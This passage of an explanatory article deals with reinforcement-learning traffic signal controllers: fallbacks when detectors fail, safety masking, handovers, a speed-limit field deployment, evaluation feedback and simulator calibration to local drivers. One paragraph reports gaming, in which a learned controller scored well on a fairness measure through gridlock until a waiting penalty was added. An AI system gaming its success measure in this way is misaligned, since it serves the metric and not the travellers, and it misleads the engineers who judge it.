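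The fallback must also work without the part that failed. Al Rafi and colleagues tested max-pressure control, a rule that gives green where the queue before the junction most exceeds the queue beyond it. In Bullhead City it handled noise well, and travel time was 130 seconds. With 70% of Tempe's detectors out, travel time was 504 seconds, longer than under the learned controller. Actuated control also depends on detectors, so it is a suitable fallback when demand is unfamiliar, but widespread detector failure calls for a fixed-time plan.

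A guard can find many dead detectors without evaluating the controller. If a lane normally carries ten vehicles in five minutes and they arrive at random, the probability of counting none in that time is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, so a reading of zero almost certainly means a fault or a closed lane.

Better training can reduce the need to switch. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), simulated detector failures raised travel time under a learned controller from 202 seconds to as much as 437, compared with 341 for fixed timings. With another version, trained with randomly missing inputs, travel time was 281 seconds under the same failure. But in tests by Al Rafi and colleagues, methods meant to cope with failed sensors often made travel times longer than they were with no countermeasure. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

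### Limits that hold under every controller

Some rules apply whichever controller is running. A minimum green keeps a signal from changing back before drivers have reacted to it. A clearance time, with yellow and then a short red on all approaches, lets vehicles leave the junction before conflicting traffic starts. Other rules prevent certain greens from following or overlapping each other.

Kwesiga and colleagues enforce these rules by masking. Before each decision, the program works out which greens are allowed and scores the others so low that the controller cannot pick them. Al Rafi and colleagues also tested a stricter environment in which the signal ignores a forbidden request and keeps its current green.

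The same layer makes a handover simple. Suppose the guard switches to a fixed-time plan three seconds into a green with a seven-second minimum, at a point when the plan gives the cross street a green. The signal holds the current green for four more seconds, then shows four seconds of yellow and two of red on all sides, so the cross street gets its green ten seconds after the switch. If the plan is coordinated with neighbouring junctions, the signal may need another cycle or two to synchronize with them.

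Kwesiga et al. and Al Rafi et al. ran each controller separately, so their results do not include any performance lost during a handover. Handing over a signal is easier than handing over a car in the middle of a merge, because the signal can hold a legal green while the new controller takes over.

The limits can also be wrong for local drivers. Engineers commonly set the yellow time to the driver's reaction time plus *v*/(2*a*), where *v* is the approach speed and *a* is a comfortable braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 3 metres per second squared, this gives 3.3 seconds at 50 km/h and 3.8 seconds at 60 km/h. If drivers in a new city approach at 60 km/h but the timing assumes 50, the yellow is about half a second too short under both the learned controller and its fallback. Switching controllers can't fix this, so engineers have to measure speeds on site.

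### One field deployment

Learned traffic signal controllers have mostly stayed in simulation. *GuideLight* (2024) states that nobody had yet deployed a reinforcement learning signal controller in the real world.

The closest field example is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where learned controllers began setting the speed limits on 67 overhead signs along 17 miles of road in March 2024. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which chooses new limits every 30 seconds. Masking prevents a drop of more than 10 mph between consecutive signs. Further checks keep the limits close to actual traffic speeds, cap them at the legal maximum and remove a single high limit between two lower ones.

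Westbound signs with the standard 70 mph maximum displayed the learned controller's speed limit unchanged 98.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for eastbound signs in the afternoon peak. Zhang and colleagues take these figures to suggest that the controllers are robust to differences between simulation and road. The evidence is weak because the checks cover only the form of the limits, so a controller based on wrong assumptions about how drivers respond could pass all of them.

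Zhang and colleagues also measured how far conditions on the road differed from the simulator. The gap was larger than the day-to-day variation. A guard could use that variation as a reference for its threshold. Their system corrects individual outputs, but they describe no mechanism for switching the learned controller off. None of these studies documents a traffic system in service that automatically switches from its learned model to a simpler one.

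### Signals change the traffic that judges them

A signal plan's results are harder to interpret than a forecast's because the plan directly determines how many vehicles get through. A forecast that only informs people has little effect on the next five minutes of traffic.

Suppose 900 vehicles an hour arrive at a traffic signal, but the signal plan gives them enough green time for only 700. A detector at the stop line counts 700, so a forecaster that correctly predicted a demand of 900 appears to be wrong by 200. If engineers retrain it on these counts, it will predict 700, and a controller that relies on the forecast will keep the green too short. Counting arrivals upstream of the queue avoids the error, as long as the queue does not reach the upstream detector.

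A controller can also score well on a measure of success while performing badly. Al Rafi and colleagues first measured fairness by how evenly a junction served its approaches. Gridlock scored well because almost no traffic moved on any approach. They corrected this by adding a penalty for waiting.

Switching back to the learned controller raises a similar problem, because a fixed-time plan may produce longer queues than those in the controller's training data. If the guard waits for queues to return to the training range, it could keep the learned controller off indefinitely, even after the original fault is gone. The rule for switching back should instead use conditions the signal hardly affects, such as whether the detectors are working and how much traffic is arriving far upstream.

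To find out which controller is better, an operator can choose at random which one runs each day. If average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and the true difference is 5 seconds, the operator needs about 63 days with each controller for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator is faster, but its results are reliable only if its simulated drivers behave like local ones.

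### Simulators fitted to foreign drivers

Traffic simulators have their own models of driver behaviour. A car-following model sets how closely drivers follow the vehicle ahead and how hard they accelerate and brake. A lane-changing model sets, among other things, which gaps they accept. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* (2022) reports that the default parameters of VISSIM, a widely used simulator, come from driving on the German autobahn and did not fully transfer to a study in China.

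Small differences in following distance can reverse a study's conclusion. At a steady speed, the time between successive cars is the time gap drivers keep, plus the time needed to cover one car length and the minimum distance between cars. Al Rafi and colleagues' standard setting has a 1-second time gap, a 0.5-metre minimum distance and 4.3-metre cars, so a lane can carry about 2,650 cars an hour at 13.39 metres per second. Their altered settings, which represent loaded vehicles or bad weather, have a 1.5-second time gap, a 2.5-metre minimum distance and 5-metre cars, which lowers capacity at that speed to about 1,750 cars an hour.

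Suppose the first set describes drivers at home, the second describes drivers abroad, and the signal is green half the time. A simulation with the home parameters gives a capacity of about 1,325 cars an hour, enough for a demand of 1,000. The real lane abroad can carry only about 875, so its queue grows by about 125 cars every hour.

Simulated lane changing can mislead in the same way. A merging car needs 1.25 attempts on average if 80% of drivers let it in, as in the simulation, but two if only half of local drivers do, so a slip road that worked in the simulation may back up. A signal controller trained in that simulator would learn from the same unrealistic merging behaviour.

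*Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (2018) calibrated five car-following models to 2,100 periods of human driving in Shanghai. The intelligent driver model performed best and also worked well in situations outside the calibration data. Its best-fitting parameters were related to the values measurable on the road but did not always equal them. An engineer therefore has to adjust the parameters until simulated cars move like the recorded ones, rather than just entering the measured local following gap into the simulator.

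A new site can reuse some of the calibration done at another. *An Assessment of Safety-Based Driver Behavior Modeling in Microscopic Simulation* describes how Essa and Sayed calibrated VISSIM at one junction and tested it at another nearby. Some parameters did not transfer, but the calibrated model still matched observed near-collisions much better than the default settings did.
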